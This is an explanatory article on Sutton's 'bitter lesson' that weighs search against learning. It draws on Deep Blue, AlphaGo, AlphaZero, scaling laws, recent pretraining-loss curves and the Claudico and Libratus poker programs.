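# The bitter lesson and language models: has search or learning paid off?

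## What Sutton argued, and what search and learning are

The bitter lesson is the thesis that, over the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human experts' knowledge of the problem. The name comes from a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of research and identified two such methods, search and learning. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned it.

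The essay came out before large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came to dominate the field. Developers built these models almost entirely through learning, using enormous quantities of text. Since 2024, developers have also let the models use far more computation while answering. Researchers disagree about what these developments show about Sutton's two methods, search and learning, partly because they use the two terms loosely.

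### The argument of the essay

Sutton began with the exponential fall in the cost of a unit of computation, which he saw as a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A research project lasts a few years at most, so a researcher can treat the available computer as fixed, and one of the few ways to improve a program on a fixed computer is to put more human knowledge into it. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the method that relied on human knowledge.

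Sutton granted that a team could in principle both encode human knowledge and scale up computation, but he thought the two conflict in practice. Time spent encoding knowledge is not spent on scaling, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

Near the end of his essay, Sutton condensed the history into four observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run it plateaus and even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales computation "by search and learning". The lesson is bitter because this approach beats the one that people preferred.

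Sutton therefore recommended that researchers favour methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he named search and learning as the two that "seem to scale arbitrarily in this way". He also argued that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry, because the world is too complex for any set of such ideas to be complete. Instead, they should build in only procedures that let a system discover these things for itself.

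Sutton's argument generalizes from past cases and isn't backed by a theorem, and its word most open to challenge is "ultimately". Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who replied to the essay as a self-described outsider, pointed out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guessed that a self-taught program of the kind that dominates board games today would have lost badly to the best hand-crafted chess machine of 1997. If so, the essay could be right about the long run and still be a poor guide for someone choosing a method for the next five years.

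### Four cases

The first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), reported in *Deep Blue* that its 480 special-purpose chips together examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the match. In three minutes it searched every line of play to a depth of about 12 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and followed forcing lines much further. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, put Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

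Sutton presented Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov as the victory of a "simpler, search-based approach" over human understanding of chess, but its engineers described a machine that also relied heavily on human knowledge. Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, such as king safety or a rook on an open file. The team had created and weighted the large majority of them by hand, whereas later programs would learn to judge positions. After Kasparov won a first match in 1996, the team decided that the machine's search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the features. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so the two matches cannot show which change mattered more, and the team credited the victory to no single factor. Nielsen called Deep Blue a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge, which seems the fairer description. Search clearly mattered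 more than learning, since automated tuning adjusted only a few of the weights, notably those for the pawns sheltering a king, and Sutton himself wrote that learning played no big role.

In speech recognition, learning mattered more than search. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models whose numbers are fitted to data. These entrants used much more computation, and they won. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on huge collections of examples, later took the field further in the same direction. Computer vision changed in a similar way. Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or image features that researchers had designed by hand, and trained neural networks replaced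 all of them. Sutton did not credit search for the progress in either field. In both, the useful knowledge came to be learned from data and stored in a model's numbers.

Sutton acknowledged that even vision networks keep convolution, a human-designed rule that applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. Nielsen quoted Danilo Rezende, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, who thought the lesson held mainly where domain knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

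Go needed both search and learning. Programmers had written usable rules for judging a chess position, but according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found heuristics that worked for Go, so programs had to learn that knowledge from game records or from playing themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the breakthrough. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo's move-proposing network, playing without search, won 85% of games against Pachi, a strong program that ran 100,000 simulated games for every move. With search added, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion 5–0. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was rated more than 2,000 points lower without search.

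### The terms, on one small board

A position in tic-tac-toe is small enough to show what all these words mean. It is X's turn.

```
 .  X  .
 .  O  X
 X  O  O
```

X can play in the top-left corner, the top-right corner or on the left edge. A program could try each move, then every reply by O, and so on until each game ends, covering 13 positions and six finished games. The top-left corner wins because it blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete both the top row and the left column, and O can block only one. If X plays either of the other moves, O takes the top-left corner and wins by completing the diagonal.

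**Search** means spending computation on a particular problem by generating candidate moves or answers, comparing them and keeping the best. In a board game, the result is a move for the current position, and the program starts over at the next one.

**Learning** means using computation to change a model's stored parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the gain carries over to later problems. A learning program might play thousands of games and, after each one, raise its rating of the positions that led to wins. Eventually it would choose the top-left corner without searching, and it might do equally well on boards it had never encountered. Learning can also pick up things that exhaustive search misses. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, an online tutorial based on an example in Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto, explains that a search program that assumes perfect play treats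 every opponent alike, so it never exploits a weak one's mistakes.

Playing those thousands of practice games takes **training compute**, the arithmetic operations a developer runs to train the model before anybody uses it. Examining 13 positions takes **inference compute**, the operations a trained model uses to work on a question, which many researchers call test-time compute. Training is done once for all later uses, while each use requires more inference compute.

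If the program cannot play every line to the end, it can judge an unfinished board with a **value function**, which is an estimate, usually learned, of how likely a partial solution is to succeed. One crude estimate is how often X wins when both sides finish the game with random moves. X wins all of these games after taking the top-left corner and half of them after either alternative. This estimate ranks the best move first, but it rates two lost positions as even, so a program that relied on it elsewhere could choose a losing move. Deep Blue's value function consisted of 8,000 features written by people. In *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), years before his famous essay, Sutton observed that Deep Blue could check its choice of move by searching but could not check its scoring function, while the backgammon program TD-Gammon assessed and improved its own.

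A **verifier** checks a finished answer. In tic-tac-toe, the verifier is the rule that three in a row wins, which is exact and very easy to apply. Proof checkers verify mathematics, and test suites check code. Another model can also act as a verifier, though a less reliable one. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, noted in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years.

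### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can easily search thirteen positions, but a game with *b* legal moves at each turn and *d* turns has about *b* to the power *d* possible sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues gave typical figures of 35 moves and 80 turns for chess, and 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. The resulting numbers of sequences have 124 and 360 digits, too many for any computer ever to list. The AlphaGo team described two ways to cut the tree down. A value function reduces its depth by letting the program stop early and estimate the outcome from that position. A policy, which assigns each legal move a probability, reduces its breadth by letting the program concentrate on plausible-looking moves.

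Tree search branches from partial solutions, scores the branches and extends the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the version used in AlphaGo, grows its tree through many short simulations. For every move *a* from a position *s* that it has reached, the program stores three numbers: the policy's initial probability *P*(*s*, *a*), the number *N*(*s*, *a*) of simulations that have taken the move, and the average result *Q*(*s*, *a*) of those simulations. Each simulation has four steps.

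1. **Select.** Starting from the current board, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where the bonus *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). Moves with good results score well, and so do moves that the policy likes but the search has hardly tried.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a position outside the tree, the program adds it and asks the policy for the probabilities of the moves from there.
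3. **Evaluate.** It estimates who is winning in the new position.
4. **Back up.** It carries that estimate back along the path it took, adding one to each *N* and updating each average *Q*.

On the board above, suppose that a poorly trained policy gives the top-right corner a probability of 0.5, the left edge 0.3 and the winning top-left corner only 0.2. Let *u* equal *P* / (1 + *N*) exactly, and let results run from −1 (X loses) to +1 (X wins). The first simulation tries the top-right corner, where the value function returns an inconclusive 0. That move's bonus falls to 0.25, so the second simulation tries the left edge, which also returns 0. The third goes back to the top-right corner, looks one move deeper and finds that O completes the diagonal, worth −1. The average for that corner drops to −0.5. The top-left corner, which the policy ranked last, now has the highest score, so the fourth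 simulation tries it. As later simulations of that move find wins, its visit count grows. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo improved on earlier Go programs most in how it evaluated positions. Earlier programs evaluated a new position by rollouts, quick games played to the end with semi-random moves, much like the crude estimate for tic-tac-toe. AlphaGo averaged a rollout result with the estimate from a value network, which DeepMind had trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program played against itself. A single pass through that network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played with AlphaGo's best policy and used 15,000 times less computation. Training the network once therefore reduced the computation needed to evaluate each leaf in later searches.

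### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaGo's first policy came from imitating human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games and trained AlphaGo Zero's network on moves found by search. Monte Carlo tree search starts from the moves the network suggests and usually finds better ones, so they called it a "policy improvement operator". Once the network learns to suggest those better moves, the next search finds even better ones. DeepMind (2017), in its announcement of the program, said that each round brings a small gain, which leads to better games and, in turn, more accurate networks.

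Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. A single network with parameters *θ* takes a position *s* and returns two things, a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the result it expects. At the start the parameters are random. The program plays against itself and runs 800 simulations before each move, and the visit counts from these give a second, better list of move probabilities, **π**. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result *z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts *θ* to reduce the quantity

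*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term shrinks as the network's forecast approaches the real result, and the middle term shrinks as its probabilities approach those the search produced. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters that discourages the network from memorising its games. In the tic-tac-toe example, the policy might give the winning corner a probability of 0.2 while the search puts 95% of its visits there. Training moves the 0.2 towards 0.95, so the search would begin with the right move on the next such board.

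AlphaZero learns from its own choices, which could entrench its errors, but the rules of the game prevent much of this. The search uses the rules to compute exactly what position follows from any move. The rules also determine the result of every finished game without using the network, so if the network misjudges who is winning, a result will sooner or later contradict it. Besides the rules, AlphaZero was given only the grid layout of the board and a few settings, such as a maximum game length.

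In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, and then lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It needed far less search because its learned network got more information from each position. Search still mattered, though, and Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

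The loop also makes it hard to separate the compute spent on search from the compute spent on learning. DeepMind used 5,000 of its first-generation AI chips to generate the self-play games by running searches, and 64 chips of a newer type to update the network. All of this counts as training compute because it happened before the finished program played a match, but most of the chips were running searches. Anyone who compares the two methods by looking only at what a program does during a match will therefore count the search done in training as learning.

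### How a language model answers

In its basic form, a language model runs no search. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. Each new token takes one pass through the network, which in the standard design requires roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, however hard the question is. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore uses about two trillion operations to write a ten-token answer, plus about 200 billion for each token of the question. That is tiny compared with the computation used in training, and very little for a difficult problem. AlphaGo's policy network is similar when it chooses moves without search. Developers can increase the computation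 by having the model write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps before the final answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of steps takes about a thousand times as much computation as writing ten. They can also sample many answers and let a verifier choose among them, which is search in the sense defined above. Whether a long chain of thought is also search is disputed.

### What the essay leaves open

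Sutton ranked neither search nor learning above the other. He called them "the two most important classes of techniques" for using massive computation, and said learning resembled search in that respect. His examples relied on the two methods to different degrees. Chess in 1997 owed little to learning, speech and vision owed little to search, and the Go programs used the results of each method in the other. He did not ask how much search a given amount of learning could replace, or the reverse, although AlphaGo's value network had already shown that some exchange was possible. Whether language models support his argument is disputed, and by 2025 Sutton considered them a dead end, according to the headline of the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. The essay also gives no rule for how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between training a model and running it on each problem.

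## The case for learning: training compute built the language models

For most of the history of language models, developers have dealt with the question Sutton left open by spending nearly the whole budget on training. The case for learning is that this spending produced the models' abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made this case again in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He granted that modern AI looks like a diverse set of techniques, but argued that most of them only harness the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a program to predict a very large body of data.

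That process is **pretraining**, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. People don't have to label the data, because the text contains the right answer at every step.

### The essay as an argument for scale

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its design and training method were much the same, but it could pick up a new task, such as translating or unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as strong evidence for the old and unpopular idea that intelligence is simple neural networks and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. "The bitter lesson is the harder and bigger, the better," Gwern wrote, borrowing Sutton's phrase for the idea.

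This version of the lesson gives search only a small role. Gwern even counted AlphaZero as a success for bigger models, noting that its finished network played at a professional level without search. But search had produced the moves the network trained on.

Gwern also argued that neural networks are "lazy", meaning that they first learn whatever most easily reduces their errors, such as memorised phrases. A small model trained on a little text can stop there. A large model trained on much of the internet is trained on far more sums than it could memorise, so the easiest way to predict them correctly is to learn a procedure for addition. The same applies to grammar, facts and reasoning, which all help to predict text. The argument explains why a task as narrow as next-token prediction might produce broad abilities, but it can't be used to predict which ability will appear at which model size.

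Training GPT-3 did not take an extraordinary amount of computation. Gwern put it at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 3,640 days), about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI used that computation to fit the model to text that people had already written, without search.

Scaling displaced one kind of search. Researchers had hoped to use computation to improve models by having programs automatically try out many network designs. Gwern had once been very interested in this work, but in a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, called it a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. The preference for simple methods has lasted. In its June 2026 report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) described its pretraining as "a simple scaling approach", in which it uses experiments to choose changes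 to architecture and data.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, roughly measures how much scale improved language models. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI listed scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 and 86.4% for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Progress on the exam had to slow after that because about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so even a model that knew every subject perfectly would score only around 93%.

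None of these models needed to deliberate before answering. A model can answer an MMLU question with one letter, and GPT-3 performs about 350 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train it, roughly 900 million times as many as it needs for an exchange of a thousand tokens. The improvements over GPT-2 were already in GPT-3's parameters before it received a question.

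A larger network also uses more computation per token, so inference compute rose by a factor of 117 from GPT-2 to GPT-3. This is a weak argument for crediting inference, since the extra operations were useful only because training had set the extra parameters, and neither model generated alternatives and compared them. Performance can also improve while inference compute falls. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, using a quarter of the computation per token. Training the two took about the same amount of compute, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text.

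Some informed observers expected much less from scale. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities. GPT-4's exam results are hard to reconcile with the first prediction. The second held up better for a while. Reasoning did improve sharply after 2024, but by then developers had added a good deal of other methods on top of pretraining.

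### The scaling law

Besides a run of good results, advocates of scale had a formula that predicts a model's **loss**, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explained how loss is calculated using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The model's loss is the average over every token in the test text. A probability of 0.1 gives a token loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.2 gives 1.6, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity.

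Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained Chinchilla, fitted the best-known version of the formula in 2022 to the losses of several hundred smaller models:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7.

*E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training can reveal which food a stranger is about to name. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and doubling the parameters cuts this term by about 21%. The third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text, and doubling the tokens cuts it by about 18%.

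Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Adding its size penalty of 0.084 and its data penalty of 0.163 to the formula's constant of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. The same formula predicts 1.99 for Gopher, which trained on 300 billion tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla needed about 6 × 10²³ operations. With ten times as much computation, a developer could multiply both *N* and *D* by the square root of ten, which gives a model with 221 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to about 1.86. The geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

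That looks like a small return on a tenfold increase in spending, and the next tenfold increase would bring a smaller one. But the return was predictable, and this persuaded developers. A company could train small models, extend the curve, and know roughly what loss a far more expensive model would reach before paying for it. Developers also had reason to think that small reductions in loss could bring large gains in ability, as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4, although the formula does not predict which abilities will improve.

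The paper's constants have since been superseded. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. In their own fit, the floor is about 1.82 and the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The formula keeps the same shape, with a floor plus penalties that shrink ever more slowly.

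Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, used a scaling law that predicts loss *L* from training compute *C* alone, with model size and data in the best proportion: *L* = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. They concluded that if hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, a developer with a fixed $1,000 budget at first falls further behind one whose budget grows every year, but later catches up, because both approach the same floor. The result assumes that every model learns from the same fixed distribution of text. Gundlach and colleagues were unsure that it would hold once models train on their own output or by reinforcement learning.

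Lower loss is useful to a buyer only if it corresponds to better performance, and the most extensive recent study of that link supports the case for training, with one exception. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores on six tests for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. Many started from the same pretrained model and differed in **post-training**, the later stages when developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. For each level of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether curves fitted to older models still described newer ones.

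On four tests, a model's pretraining compute predicted the best score anyone was likely to get from it to within two percentage points. The clearest exception was competition mathematics, where the best attainable score at a given level of compute kept rising. Raw pretrained models already scored close to the best attainable on knowledge tests, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Pretraining therefore accounts well for a model's knowledge but less well for its reasoning.

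### A cost that users share

Learning also suits a product that many people use for many things, because the one-off cost of training is spread across all those uses. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and the electricity to generate 100 pages of output at 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents.

Learning has advantages besides cost. A search needs some way to compare candidates, and most chatbot requests have no equivalent of the rules of chess. A person who wants a letter of condolence, or a plain explanation of a lease, cannot supply a program that scores the drafts. Pretraining avoids this problem because it only needs to compare the predicted token with the real one, which it can do for any text on any subject. An improvement to the parameters also applies to all of the model's uses at once. The argument is weaker for someone with a single, very valuable problem and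 a reliable way to check the answer, because a long search may then be worth the money.

### Is the text running out?

Under the scaling law, a shortage of data limits how much a larger model can help. A developer limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not reduce the data penalty of 0.163, so with the published constants even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85. That is barely below the 1.86 from a single tenfold increase in compute, balanced between model size and data. An early essay on OpenAI's scaling research, *the scaling inconsistency*, explained why dataset size would soon replace model size as the limiting factor.

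Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the objection famous. In a December 2024 lecture, he said that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end. In a 2025 interview, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

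Measurements OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that he had a point about those years. Pachocki reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, after which the loss stayed almost flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models.

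The loss began to fall much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated that it had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. On this code, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for Astra. Raschka concluded that pretraining had never plateaued and had only become boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention.

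The claim that progress "never plateaued" is hard to defend for OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then quickly applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity. If that is right, the plateau reflected engineering trouble more than a shortage of text, and the rapid progress that followed was partly catching up and shouldn't be extrapolated.

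The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Anthropic's figures, from a different test, make a pure artefact less likely because they also show a flat stretch followed by a fall, though a gentler one than OpenAI's. The loss for its Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, and Anthropic's loss then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

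If Sutskever's forecast meant that more pretraining would improve models very little, it was wrong by late 2026. The published curves plot loss against time, though Raschka wished they had training compute on the horizontal axis. They do not show whether or how the developers overcame the shortage of text.

That missing axis matters a good deal to the claim that training *compute* built the models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that better algorithms had become the main source of the growth in capability.

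This fits Sutton's essay better than it fits the simple story that bigger runs make better models. Sutton recommended methods that make good use of computation, and he set no minimum size for a single run. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Many of the better algorithms also depend on scale. Davidson (2026) explained in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations help little or even do harm in small training runs, and that their benefit grows with training compute.

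### What prediction loss misses

Pachocki had published his curve because he wanted AI companies to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none would cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He treated loss as the closest thing to a measure of general intelligence because he thought new and surprising capabilities come mainly from better prediction. He noted that groundbreaking results in mathematics had begun with a model whose loss was about 0.76.

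Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve and objected to basing a limit on loss. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit based on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. It would also be easy to game, since customers do not pay for low loss and a developer could let it get worse at almost no commercial cost.

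Kaplan set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
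| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Losses can still be compared within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was clearly less capable, so a cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 first.

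The timing also supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began improving 90% faster in April 2024, in the middle of the period when OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) found it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

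Kaplan's figures show that better next-token prediction does not explain all recent progress, and Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his measure. The figures are much weaker evidence against the broader case for learning, because reinforcement learning also changes a model's stored parameters and so counts as learning.

The harder problem for the advocates of learning is that o1 and o3, unlike GPT-4o, also write long chains of thought before they answer. Their scores therefore reflect both additional training and far more inference compute, and the table cannot show how much each contributed. The scores of the three Sonnets have the same ambiguity. Claude 3.6 gained 2.9 points on its predecessor without extended reasoning, while Claude 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering, gained another 7.6.

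## The case for search: letting a model think longer

Kaplan's scores for o1 and o3 mix the effect of extra training with the effect of extra thinking. Games give cleaner evidence, because a programmer can switch off a program's search and have it play again. Noam Brown built the best-known case for search on such evidence. He wrote poker programs as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University and later helped to develop o1 at OpenAI. He ended *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, with Sutton's line about search and learning. He complains that developers of language models spent years scaling up learning and hardly touched search, although poker and Go had already shown how much search could add.

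### Poker before and after planning

In spring 2015 Claudico, a program Brown built with Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. In this game each player holds two hidden cards, up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so no program can store a strategy for each one.

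Claudico's designers simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical and allowing only a few bet sizes. The program computed a strategy for this smaller game over several months on 961 processor cores, and during the match it mostly looked up its moves in that strategy. It lost by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets), according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015). The result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

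Some of the losses came directly from the lookup. When a professional bet an amount that was missing from the smaller game, Claudico rounded it to a size that the game included. In one hand, this made it count its chips in the pot as about 7,000 when it had put in nearly 10,000, and it folded a hand it should have played. Adding more bet sizes would have reduced the rounding errors, but it would soon have made the smaller game too big to solve.

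Brown concluded that the program needed to plan during the hand. Claudico already did a little of this, so the 2015 match was not a test of play without search. Ganzfried reported that it recomputed its strategy in real time for the last betting round, and that Doug Polk, one of its opponents, thought this was the strongest part of its play.

Hidden cards make search harder than it is in chess. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explained the difficulty with a coin that only player 1 can see. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 if it is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails. Or she can make player 2 guess, which earns her $1 if the guess is wrong and costs her $1 if it is right. Player 2 does best by guessing heads a quarter of the time and tails three-quarters of the time. With heads, player 1 then expects 0.75 − 0.25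 = $0.50 from the guess, and with tails she expects −$0.50. Selling pays the same, so she cannot gain on average. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2 should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing game has not changed.

A program that searches only from the current position would miss this, because the right play depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that the tree search that worked in Go does not work in games like poker. To work around this, Claudico's solver assumed that the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy up to that point, which a clever opponent can exploit.

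Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm entered in a second match in 2017, used a safer method. It also began with a precomputed strategy for a simplified game, which they called a blueprint. From the third betting round onwards, it built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it in real time. For any cards the opponent might hold, the calculation let an imaginary opponent either enter the newly solved part of the game or take the payoff that the blueprint predicted, so the new strategy had to hold up against all of those possible cards. If the opponent bet an unexpected amount, Libratus added that exact bet to its model and solved the rest of the hand again.

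This can work even when the blueprint is poor, because the search depends mainly on the blueprint's estimates of how much each position is worth. In Brown and Sandholm's example from a smaller poker game, a strategy computed on a simplified version 0.02% of the size of the full game would lose 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a perfect opponent, about three times what flawless play would lose. The simplified version still gave an estimate of 35 thousandths for the value of the game, close to the true figure of 37.

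In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals, two of whom had faced Claudico, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Claudico had lost by about 92 thousandths per hand. Their training budgets do not look very different. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* gives 3 million core-hours for Libratus, while three months on Claudico's 961 cores would come to about 2.1 million.

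The match does not isolate the effect of search, because Libratus also computed responses each night to bet sizes the professionals had favoured that day. Games against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, are a better test. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm reported that the blueprint alone lost to it by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand. With search, Libratus won by 63 ± 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24.

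### Where the 100,000 comes from

In a 2024 talk that VentureBeat reported, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is his most quoted figure, but it does not describe either match. He "literally thought it was a bug" when he saw the result, having spent three years of his doctorate scaling his models up by a factor of 100.

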